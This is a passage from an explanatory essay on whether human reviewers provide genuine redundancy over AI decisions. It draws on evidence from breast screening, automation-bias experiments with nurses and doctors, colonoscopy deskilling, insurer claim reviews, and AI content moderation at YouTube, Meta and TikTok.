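EDITH will report the cancers AI finds years before it has reliable data on those AI misses. Its main analysis will test whether AI finds at least one additional cancer per 1,000 women, with no more than two additional recalls per 1,000. Recruitment is due to continue until November 2028, and reliable figures on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, will take about three years after that. A good first result would therefore not show how many cancers the second human reader would have caught.

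The Royal College of Radiologists' *Real potential but not a quick fix* welcomes the trial but warns that it will not solve the immediate shortage of radiologists. The earlier studies give one reason for caution about workload, which is that some services use radiographers, who are not doctors, for ordinary readings but not for arbitration. In these services, replacing a reader with AI would save radiographers' time but give more work to the specialists who arbitrate.

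### When nobody reads the scan

Leaving some mammograms unread would save much more time. In the simulations that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, AI cleared 20% to 70% of scans without a human reader. Lauritzen's Danish simulation (2022), the largest of them, found about one fewer cancer per 10,000 women than ordinary double reading (6.81 versus 6.91 per 1,000). Dahlblom's Swedish simulation (2023), which left about half of the scans unread, found about four fewer per 10,000 (8.19 versus 8.60 per 1,000).

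A more recent Norwegian study supports the same conclusion. Moshina and colleagues analyzed 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms, as discussed in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026). If radiologists had read only the scans that the AI rated high-risk, they would have read about 70% fewer scans and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

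That is a small share, but if the Norwegian percentages had applied in the year of English results described earlier, about 190 of the 7,055 cancers would have been in scans that nobody read. To find them, someone would have had to read about 564,000 scans, or roughly 3,000 for each cancer, compared with about 1,300 for each additional cancer that the existing second reader finds. Reading the low-risk scans would therefore be a less efficient use of a radiologist's time than the current second reading. A programme could find more cancers overall if it used the time saved to read high-risk scans more thoroughly or to do more ultrasounds.

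However, the women in the unread group would lose their only human check, and they would not necessarily benefit from the time saved. A clinic would also lose the comparison with a human reader that can reveal a fault in the AI. Reading a small random sample of the cleared scans would help reveal large faults, but at one cancer per 3,000 scans, detecting a modest fault would take a long time.

Some AI systems already read medical images without a human reader. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage from diabetes in photographs of the retina. Clinic staff take the photographs, and the system recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another screen in 12 months. In the trial that supported the authorisation, led by the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, it flagged 87% of the patients who had more than mild disease and correctly cleared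 91% of the others.

In 2022, the company Oxipit obtained European approval for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds nothing abnormal. Radiologists still read the rest.

Both systems keep a human check on positive results. An eye specialist examines patients whom IDx-DR refers, and a radiologist reads any X-ray that ChestLink does not clear. Negative results depend on other protections. A doctor has usually ordered the chest X-ray for a reason, and if the report is normal but the patient is still coughing blood, the doctor can order a CT scan, which doesn't depend on the AI having been right. Diabetic eye disease usually develops slowly, so next year's photographs offer another chance to find it, although the same program may miss the same kind of damage again.

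It also matters what the AI would replace. Many people with diabetes miss their yearly eye examination, and for them an AI-read photograph at an ordinary clinic adds a check they would otherwise not have. Leaving a mammogram to AI alone is harder to justify, at least in a country where two people read each one. The AI would replace both readers, and the woman usually has no symptoms and may not be screened again for three years.

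## Does a person who watches the AI count as a second check?

Hospitals and insurers that hand a decision to software usually promise that a person will check the result. That person adds redundancy only if she has evidence of her own, such as a scan or an examination of the patient, and the time and skill to judge it. Someone who sees only the AI's score has nothing to compare it with. The checker also needs the authority to change the result and a reason to use that authority, since wrongly overruling the AI can be harder to explain afterwards than wrongly agreeing with it.

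An organisation can lose any of these while its procedures still list a human reviewer. The 737 MAX pilots had too little time and information, while Uber's operator in Tempe had both but was looking at her phone. Experiments in medicine suggest that people can also look carefully at good evidence and still follow the machine.

### Nurses who followed a wrong prediction

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to monitor patients remotely. According to Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), each participant reviewed ten cases and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Every case included vital signs and lab results. Some also included an AI's estimate of the chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, AI notes highlighting relevant data, or both.

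*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases when they had AI predictions. They did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. A 100% drop means that participants were no more worried about the emergencies than about the other patients, and a larger drop means that they were more worried about the patients who were safe.

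The algorithm did poorly on some cases that nurses found easy on their own. The nurses could therefore have been a good second check, because they and the algorithm made mistakes on different patients. But their judgments became much less independent once they saw the prediction. Notes that did not support the prediction made little difference. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong, so urging them to try harder would probably not have helped.

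Most participants were students working on old cases, and the researchers deliberately included badly wrong predictions. The figures show how poorly a person and an AI can do together when the AI fails, but not how often that would happen on a ward.

Experienced specialists are also susceptible. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly, but only 46% when a supposed AI suggested the wrong answer. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the AI was simulated and was wrong in 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than a real product would be.

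Sánchez also describes an eye-tracking study of what happens when an AI fails to mark a cancer. Ten NHS readers interpreted 60 mammogram examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers had chosen an unusually high share of cases that the AI got wrong.

Even so, a reader who defers this much still catches some of the AI's misses. In the earlier invented example, the AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and a person working separately catches 4.4 of those. If the person saw the AI's result and was weakened in the same proportion as the NHS readers, they would catch about 2.4. Together, the AI and the person would miss 7.6% of cancers, compared with 5.6% if the person read the scans separately and 10% if the AI worked alone.

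### Doctors given wrong answers by a language model

Training in the limits of AI does not seem to be enough protection. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI answers critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The other half could consult recommendations into which the researchers had inserted serious errors for three of the cases.

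Doctors with the flawed AI advice scored an average of 73.3% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with the unaltered advice. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

No group in this trial worked without AI, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of right advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises another experiment that separates the two. It involved 223 health professionals, and those who saw incorrect AI recommendations did significantly worse than they did without AI.

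Some of this is ordinary deference to advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. A nurse who tells a colleague the dose before asking her to check it creates much the same problem. A fair comparison is therefore between a person who has seen the AI's answer and a person who has seen a colleague's, and the AI may be no worse on that comparison.

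Better information can help a doctor decide when to doubt an AI's recommendation. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained to use AI worked on six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, and errors were planted in three. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings by models from three other developers. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors. They had evidence from outside the model they were checking, though its value depends on the other models not making the same mistake.

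Evidence from real clinics is scarcer and more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, researchers tried to distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had not, and did little better than chance. This is good evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot wholesale. However, the comparison covers all the notes together, so it can't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

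### Second readers who distrusted the machine

Radiologists in Strasbourg were, if anything, more critical of an AI than of each other. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had four second readers review the mammograms of 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Each second reader could see the first reader's marks. A random half of these marks came from a commercial AI and the other half from one of five radiologists, and the second readers knew the source in only half of the cases.

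After a wrong first opinion, the odds that the second reader would reach the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion had come from the AI. Second readers corrected an AI error in 19.1% of readings when they knew that the AI had gone first and in 13.6% when they did not, which is the opposite of what automation bias would predict.

Most of the errors the second readers corrected were false alarms. The AI raised more of these than the radiologists did, and the second readers had read a summary of its common failures, so they had good reason to doubt it. They were best at rejecting errors that were easy to check, correcting 63% of the AI's false alarms over large, benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those over benign masses.

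The second readers were much less successful with missed cancers. They found 20 of the 52 cancers that the AI and human first readers, combined, had missed. They also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that a human first reader had marked. The AI and the human first readers had been about equally sensitive on their own. With a second reader, the final decisions caught 85.2% of cancers when the AI had gone first and 90.7% when a radiologist had.

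These readers worked without earlier mammograms and saw far more cancer than they would in normal screening, which probably made them more alert. One of the researchers also works for the company that makes the AI. Still, the 13 dismissed cancers fit the pattern in London, where arbitrators overruled 93 correct AI recalls, so a reviewer can fail by trusting the AI too little as well as too much.

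An AI that makes visible mistakes may keep its reviewers more alert than a better one. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI tools of different quality. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, those with the poor tool spent longer on each application and verified its claims, while those with the better tool worked faster and delegated more. Dell'Acqua does not recommend using worse AI, but a hospital that upgrades its software can't assume that its doctors will check the new version as carefully as they checked the old one.

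Some faults are also invisible to anyone who reviews one patient at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis warning system from the software company Epic before independent researchers tested it. Sánchez reports that the researchers evaluated 38,455 hospital stays and found that the system missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false. A nurse would have noticed the false alerts but could not have worked out the share of cases the system missed, because that required comparing thousands of records with what had happened to the patients.

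### Do doctors lose the skill to catch mistakes?

A competent reviewer may get worse if the AI does most of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI tools can mark suspicious areas on the video as the doctor works.

Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it in some colonoscopies but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

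This was an observational study, so something other than AI may explain the fall. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who noted that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods. Busier doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Osmani also doubted that people with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might have changed their habits instead.

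Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The later group included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas. That should have raised the detection rate slightly, which makes the result harder to dismiss. But the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and inspection time could strongly affect what they found. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change.

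A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted procedures in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across. This measure is simpler than the Polish one because it doesn't need a laboratory test.

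| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range excludes a decline as large as the Polish study's main estimate, but not a smaller one. Six of the 13 doctors found fewer polyps at the end than at the start, and five found more.

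The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, although doctors' skills can change over three years for other reasons.

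A temporary loss would still matter for redundancy. If the software breaks down during a procedure or fails to mark a growth, the patient needs the doctor to be good at finding adenomas that day, and recovering the habit over the following months would be too late.

For patients, though, the loss has to be weighed against what AI adds while it works. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues, in their reply to letters about their study, warn that deskilling could explain some of that gap if the doctors in the comparison groups had grown used to AI. They call their study hypothesis-generating, which seems right given the Norwegian result.

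One of those letters offers a more favourable interpretation. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may shift their attention from spotting growths to other tasks, such as checking that they have seen the whole bowel. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Among other measures, they suggest regular practice with the AI switched off.

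The risk may be greatest with software that is good but not consistently so. In the Tuck School of Business podcast *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, professors Alva Taylor and Rob Shumsky describe this middle range as a danger zone. People stay in practice with bad software because they have to correct it, and near-perfect software rarely needs correcting. Software between the two lets people's skills fade but still makes mistakes that only a skilled person would catch.

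### Reviewers who sign without reading

A skilled reviewer adds nothing if she never looks at the case. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported on internal records from the American health insurer Cigna. A program called PxDx compared each claim with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover that test or treatment. It passed claims that did not match to a company doctor, who could reject them in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

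Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool that used no AI and helped doctors get paid faster. It also said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. The timing matters, because a patient who gets an unexpected bill is in less danger than one who can't get treatment. But nobody can check a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so the software in effect made the decision, and the doctor's signature added no second judgment.

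UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long older patients would need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. Families who sued the company in November 2023 alleged that it relied on these estimates to stop paying too early, while patients were still receiving care, and overrode the patients' own doctors. UnitedHealth said that the tool only helped staff plan care, and that the company based coverage decisions on Medicare's rules and the terms of each patient's plan.

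Staff might have followed the estimates anyway because of the targets they were given. In 2023, the health news site STAT reported that a UnitedHealth subsidiary had told case managers to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. An employee with such a target could see the patient's records and might have the skill to judge them, but would have a strong reason not to disagree with the prediction.

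The families also alleged that more than 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the first figure doesn't show that 90% of all denials were wrong. But if the second figure is even roughly right, appeals could correct very few of the mistakes. The process relied on old and ill patients to provide the check that the reviewer should have provided.

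In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims against UnitedHealth but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed. The next month, a federal judge in California allowed part of a case against Cigna to continue. Neither ruling decided whether the insurer had broken the law.

Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues (2025) call this kind of arrangement "decision substitution" presented as decision support. They give the example of a patient who can't walk on level ground. An algorithm might classify her as fit to go home because her medical record omits the several flights of stairs up to her home. A nurse could learn about the stairs by talking to her for a minute, but only if the nurse's job allowed time for that and let her change the plan.

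Some staff don't have that authority. In a survey of American nurses reported by Advisory Board (2024), 40% of those whose workplaces used automated scores to predict patients' outcomes and needs said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgment. They may still have been able to act on their judgment in other ways, such as calling a doctor. But anyone else relying on the score would not know that the nurse at the bedside disagreed.

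Blame can also discourage disagreement. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin describes social workers who use algorithms to assess risks to children. People blame the workers for ignoring the data if they overrule the software and a child is hurt, but they also blame the workers for following the software if it proves biased. Htin also writes that people under pressure, such as emergency-room staff, default to the automated output, which creates "a single point of failure disguised as a dual-verification system". That description fits the Cigna reviews well but fits the Strasbourg radiologists poorly, because they had the images and could easily say no.

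### When overruling the AI makes things worse

The opposite complaint is that people interfere too much. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 American doctors on complex written cases. Doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, well above the doctors who could consult it.

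The researchers did not measure why. Some doctors may have asked GPT-4 poor questions, and others may have rejected good answers that contradicted their first impression. The study also used tidy case summaries that people had already written. In a clinic, someone has to question and examine the patient, which GPT-4 did not do here.

A larger body of evidence supports this. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the person was better alone and to hurt when the AI was.

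Simple arithmetic shows why a reviewer can become a liability as AI improves. Suppose that the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

e × c > (1 − e) × s

If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewer corrects half of those mistakes but spoils 3% of the right answers, the error rate falls to 7.7%. If a better AI is wrong in 2% of cases, the same reviewer raises the error rate to about 3.9%. The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but the better AI leaves fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil.

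This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, and they often aren't. It may be worth spoiling three harmless decisions to stop one fatal dose of heparin. An organisation can also limit what the reviewer may change. If a nurse can stop a drug that the AI has approved but can't give one that it has rejected, her mistakes will cause delays and extra work but will rarely poison a patient.

A person's judgment may also add no information. At six emergency departments in New York, triage nurses and a machine-learning model each predicted whether patients would need to stay in hospital. Across 46,912 visits, the model was right 85.4% of the time and the nurses 81.6%, according to epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025). Combining the two predictions was no better than using the model alone.

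That is a strong reason not to spend nurses' time on this particular forecast, which mainly helps a hospital plan its beds. It is weaker evidence that the nurses were worthless as a backup, because averages over ordinary visits are a poor guide to a day when the model receives faulty data or a new disease arrives. On such a day, even a nurse who is normally less accurate than the model could be the only one to notice that its predictions make no sense.

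### Dividing the work between doctors and AI

If reviewers accept too many wrong answers and reject too many right ones, one solution is to stop asking two parties to judge the same thing. Pranav Rajpurkar, a computer scientist at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol proposed this for radiology in *Beyond Assistance* (2025), describing three ways to separate the roles. The AI can do preparatory work, such as summarising a patient's history, before the radiologist interprets the scan. The radiologist can interpret the scan first and leave the AI to write the report. Or the clinic can divide up whole cases, with the AI handling some alone, doctors handling others alone, and both working on the rest.

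The first two arrangements don't necessarily remove a check on the diagnosis, because the radiologist still judges the original images. They can make that judgment more independent, since the AI offers no diagnosis to copy. But they add steps where one mistake may be enough to cause harm. If an AI summary omits a previous cancer, the radiologist may never learn of it, and if an AI report says "left" instead of "right", someone has to read it carefully enough to notice.

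Allocating whole cases to the AI reduces redundancy more, because no person judges those images. An English breast-screening clinic would lose two readers for each such case, and a typical American clinic would lose its only reader.

The rule for dividing the cases can itself become a single point of failure. A clinic would naturally give the AI the scans on which it is most confident and send the rest to a doctor. This works well for scans the AI finds difficult, but if it confidently mistakes a cancer for normal tissue, no doctor will see that scan. The Danish and Swedish simulations of unread mammograms suggest that such cancers are few.

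Dividing cases between the AI and a reviewer saves the reviewer's time and avoids the reviewer's mistakes. But it also ends the routine comparison of the AI's decisions with a person's, which is a clinic's quickest way to notice a fault like the badly set threshold in London.

Whether the division is worthwhile therefore depends on how good the existing human check is. Replacing Cigna's 1.2-second reviews with an openly automatic decision would lose almost nothing, and would at least make clear that no doctor had considered the claim. Removing a radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the AI's answer would lose much more. The Ohio State nurses fall in between, because they could catch many of the algorithm's mistakes until they saw its prediction.

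## What happens to the second check in content moderation?

Social media platforms make far more decisions than hospitals do, and moderators never see most posts. Replacing moderators with AI therefore mainly affects the small share of posts that software or users have already flagged.

### A post's path through a large platform

Suppose someone posts a photo with a caption that could be a threat or a joke between friends. Most platforms follow roughly the same steps. Software first compares the photo with digital fingerprints of images that people have already identified as illegal, such as pictures of child abuse. If nothing matches, a classifier (a program trained on past decisions) estimates the probability that the post breaks the rules. The platform automatically removes posts with very high scores, leaves up those with low scores, and sends some of those in between to a human moderator.

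Once a post is up, other users can report it. YouTube lets any logged-in user flag a video and has human reviewers assess the reports. If a platform removes a post, the author can usually appeal. In the EU, an author who loses the appeal can go to an independent dispute body, although its rulings don't bind the platform.

| Step | Can someone save a harmless post? | Can someone catch a harmful post? |
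|---|---|---|
| Matching with known material | Rarely, because removal is usually automatic | Only if it copies something already on the list |
| Classifier score | Only if the score is low enough to avoid automatic removal | Only if the score is high enough |
| Human queue | Yes, the moderator can clear it | Yes, the moderator can remove it |
| User report | No | Yes, if someone sees the post and reports it |
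| Appeal to the platform | Yes, if the author appeals | In the EU, yes, if the person who reported it appeals |
| Outside dispute body | In the EU, yes, if the platform accepts the ruling | In the EU, yes, if the platform accepts the ruling |

### Harmful posts that nobody reports

When software wrongly removes a post, the author can see that it is gone and may want it back. If the software leaves a threat up, the error lasts until someone reports it. People who trade abuse images in a private group have good reason not to report them, and the child in the images probably doesn't know the images are there.

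In March 2019, a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, livestreamed his attack on a mosque. Facebook said that its software did not detect the video, that fewer than 200 people watched it live, and that none of them reported it during the broadcast. The first report came 12 minutes after it ended. Once staff had identified the video, matching software helped Facebook remove 1.5 million copies in the next 24 hours, 1.2 million of which were blocked before anyone could see them.

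EU law reduces the imbalance by letting people appeal when a platform leaves up something they reported. Appeals Centre Europe is one of the outside dispute bodies, and its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers a year of its rulings. Where the centre could examine the content, it disagreed with 63% of more than 2,100 decisions to leave a post up and 52% of nearly 600 decisions to remove one. People mostly dispute decisions they think are wrong, so these figures are not the platforms' error rates.

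Campaign groups brought many of the cases about posts that platforms had left up. The Slovak association digiQ submitted posts attacking Roma, migrants and other groups, and Appeals Centre Europe ruled against the platform in 84% of those it reviewed. Most of the posts were in Slovak, and the platforms' filters had either passed them or never assessed them. But of more than 1,000 rulings in cases from digiQ and two similar groups, the centre knows of only a handful that platforms carried out. The groups were a good independent check on what the software had missed, but they could not make platforms act.

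### What happened when YouTube sent its reviewers home

In spring 2020, the pandemic forced YouTube to let software make many decisions that people normally made. The software is long out of date, but the episode is still a useful natural experiment because a large platform suddenly lost much of its human check and published figures from before and after.

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that software normally flagged videos and people then assessed them. Every quarter, the reviewers cleared millions of the flagged videos. When most reviewers were at home, YouTube let the software remove more videos without review, rather than remove only what the remaining staff had time to check. It accepted lower accuracy as a result, particularly for violent extremism and child safety.

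Removals rose from 5.6 million to 11.4 million, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The number of appeals comes from MyJoyOnline, and the other figures in the table are calculated from these numbers and YouTube's reinstatement rates.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.6 million | 11.4 million |
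| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated, roughly | 41,000 | 163,000 |

Appeals doubled only because removals doubled. People appealed about the same share of removals as before, even though an appeal was now twice as likely to succeed. This suggests that appeals did not make up for the missing reviewers. If just 10% of the removals were wrong, that would be about 1.1 million videos, and YouTube reinstated only about one-seventh that many.

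YouTube limited the damage by putting more staff on appeals. It also did not give creators a strike (a formal penalty) when software removed a video without human review, unless YouTube was very confident that the video broke the rules.

YouTube made its software remove more videos at the same time as it lost reviewers. International Business Times' *YouTube Escalates Automated Content Moderation, Bans Thousands Of Innocent Videos* notes that people stuck at home may also have uploaded more. The extra mistakes therefore came from a combination of changes, and we can't tell from the figures how many each one caused.

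Facebook's staff shortage instead led it to take down less content. Appeals stopped on Instagram, which Facebook owns. The digital rights group EFF reports that users appealed about 8,100 removals of alleged terrorist content in the first quarter of 2020 and none in the second, when Instagram removed more than 380,000 such posts. This was a common-cause failure, since the staff shortage weakened both the review before a removal and the appeal after it. YouTube kept its appeals working by moving staff to them.

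### Fewer moderators and more language models

Platforms are now choosing to do what YouTube did in an emergency, with much better software. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March that it would use AI for more enforcement over the next few years and use fewer outside contractors. By June, language models were handling about half of the review requests that used to go to people, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta wanted AI to do 90% of the work for some types of content by the end of the year. The newsletter Shopifreaks (2026) reports that Meta's moderation staff for the EU fell from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900 in its latest report.

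TikTok has made similar cuts. According to Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks job losses, TikTok announced plans in July 2025 to cut about 165 jobs in Berlin, 150 of them in trust and safety. A month later, hundreds of British moderators learned that their jobs were at risk. Social Media Today reports that in the second half of 2025, TikTok's software handled 93.8% of the violations the company acted on in the EU without a person reviewing them first.

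Language models can also add a check. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the company had started using them for a second opinion on some posts before taking action. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) adds that some removals now need several layers of review. A harmless post that the first system flags therefore has another chance to stay up, although how much that helps depends on whether the second model makes different mistakes.

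Meta also uses language models to take posts out of the human review queue when the models are very confident that the posts are harmless. This gives moderators more time for likely violations, but if a model mistakes a real threat for a harmless post, no moderator will see it. Both uses of the models reduce wrongful removals but make it easier for harmful posts to stay up.

### What published error rates leave out

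Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. By the third quarter of 2025, less than 10% of removals on Facebook and less than 13% on Instagram were mistakes, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

A platform can make fewer wrongful removals simply by removing less. Social Media Today points out that Meta's own detection of bullying fell by 20% as its mistakes declined. The Danish report *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* cites research by the group Digitalt Ansvar that found Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74% during 2025. Meta replies that harmful content remained about as common as before in most categories, which would mean that many of the lost removals would not have protected anyone. One exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook, which rose in early 2025 from 0.06–0.07% of views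 to about 0.09%, partly because of Meta's efforts to make fewer mistakes.

TikTok reports that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the EU were correct. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* says TikTok made about 112 million removals there in six months, so a 2.4% error rate would mean roughly 2.5 million wrongful removals. The true number would be higher if TikTok counted every removal that wasn't successfully challenged as correct. Worldwide, TikTok reinstated about 8.4 million (4.8%) of the 175 million videos it removed in the last quarter of 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

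All these rates describe posts that a platform removed. They don't measure how many threats its software let through, which is where the second check is weakest. To estimate that, a platform needs people to label a random sample of everything users see, as Meta does to measure how common violations are. But Meta is starting to use AI for this measurement too, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), and that can make the measurement less independent of the enforcement software. If both systems fail to recognise the same slang, harmful posts that use it will stay up and also be missing from the statistics.

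The same report mentions a bug that briefly more than doubled wrongful removals in late 2025. Like the badly set threshold in London, it affected many decisions at once, but Meta noticed it and the rate came back down.

### How accurate were human moderators?

The platforms have a strong case for automation, beginning with volume. People added hundreds of billions of posts and other items to Facebook and Instagram in one quarter of 2025. TikTok's Berlin moderators each reviewed up to 1,000 videos a day, according to Influencer Marketing Hub's *TikTok’s AI Moderation Gamble Faces German Union Resistance*. At that pace, checking even 100 billion items once in a quarter would take more than a million people working eight hours every day, with less than 30 seconds per item.

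Content moderation can also injure the people who do it. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. Meta wants AI to take over repetitive reviews of graphic material, which would benefit moderators even if accuracy didn't improve.

AI can supply a check that people never did, because software can act within seconds and combine evidence that means little to a reviewer looking at one item. Meta describes a case in which someone logged in to an account from a new location, then changed the password and edited the profile. Each step looked harmless in isolation, but the AI identified a hijacking. In another test, Meta's AI found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught.

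Human reviewers were not especially accurate either. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that its review teams made the wrong call in more than one in ten cases, depending on the type of content. In 2017, ProPublica asked Facebook about 49 decisions that users had disputed, mostly over hate speech left up. Facebook admitted that its reviewers had been wrong in 22 of them. In six others, the post broke the rules but no reviewer had judged it, for example because users had flagged it incorrectly.

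Casey Newton of The Verge reported in 2019 that auditors re-examined a sample of each moderator's decisions at a Facebook contractor in Phoenix. The moderators were scoring about 92%, against a target of 95%. The audits were a second check, but they covered few posts, and a moderator scored well by predicting what the auditor would say.

People often disagree about what breaks a rule, even when nobody is rushing them. In a 2016 study, Björn Ross and colleagues asked people whether German tweets about refugees were hate speech. Their agreement scored between 0.18 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Showing people Twitter's definition of hateful conduct did not make them more consistent. Professional moderators have longer rules and more training, so they probably agree more often.

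As in breast screening, differences between two moderators let the second catch some of the first one's mistakes. But moderation has no test like a biopsy to settle whether an ambiguous joke was a threat, so a third moderator can only add another opinion.

Meta says its language models make 13% fewer errors than people and find 10% more violations, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The reduction in errors is modest. If people are wrong in 10% of cases, the models would be wrong in 8.7%. Some employees told the Financial Times that the models still removed harmless posts and that Meta was introducing them with too little oversight.

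The comparison also depends on who decides the right answer. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company tests each system against its most experienced reviewers, and the models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions. If reviewers have always mistaken a dialect's slang for abuse, a model that learns the same mistake may look accurate in the test. A human who hears the appeal may also make that mistake.

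Replacing a single hurried moderator with a language model probably does little harm to the first decision and may well improve it. Human judgment matters more on appeal, when the user can explain something that was not in the post.

### Wrongful account bans in 2025

In the summer of 2025, many people complained that Meta had wrongly banned them from Facebook and Instagram, in some cases for alleged child sexual exploitation. More than 27,000 people signed a petition that blamed the company's AI and described its appeals process as unfit for purpose. One man in Aberdeen told the BBC that he appealed on the day Instagram suspended him, but Meta made the ban permanent and disabled his Facebook account too. Meta restored his accounts and apologised after the BBC contacted its press office, and it reversed other bans in the same way.

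Meta admitted that a technical error had suspended some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem with accounts. Nobody outside the company knows how many of the bans were wrong, or how many came from AI. The number of complaints doesn't settle this, because people who had broken the rules could complain too. But Meta reversed some bans after a journalist contacted it, even though the facts had not changed, which is evidence that its ordinary appeals had failed in those cases.

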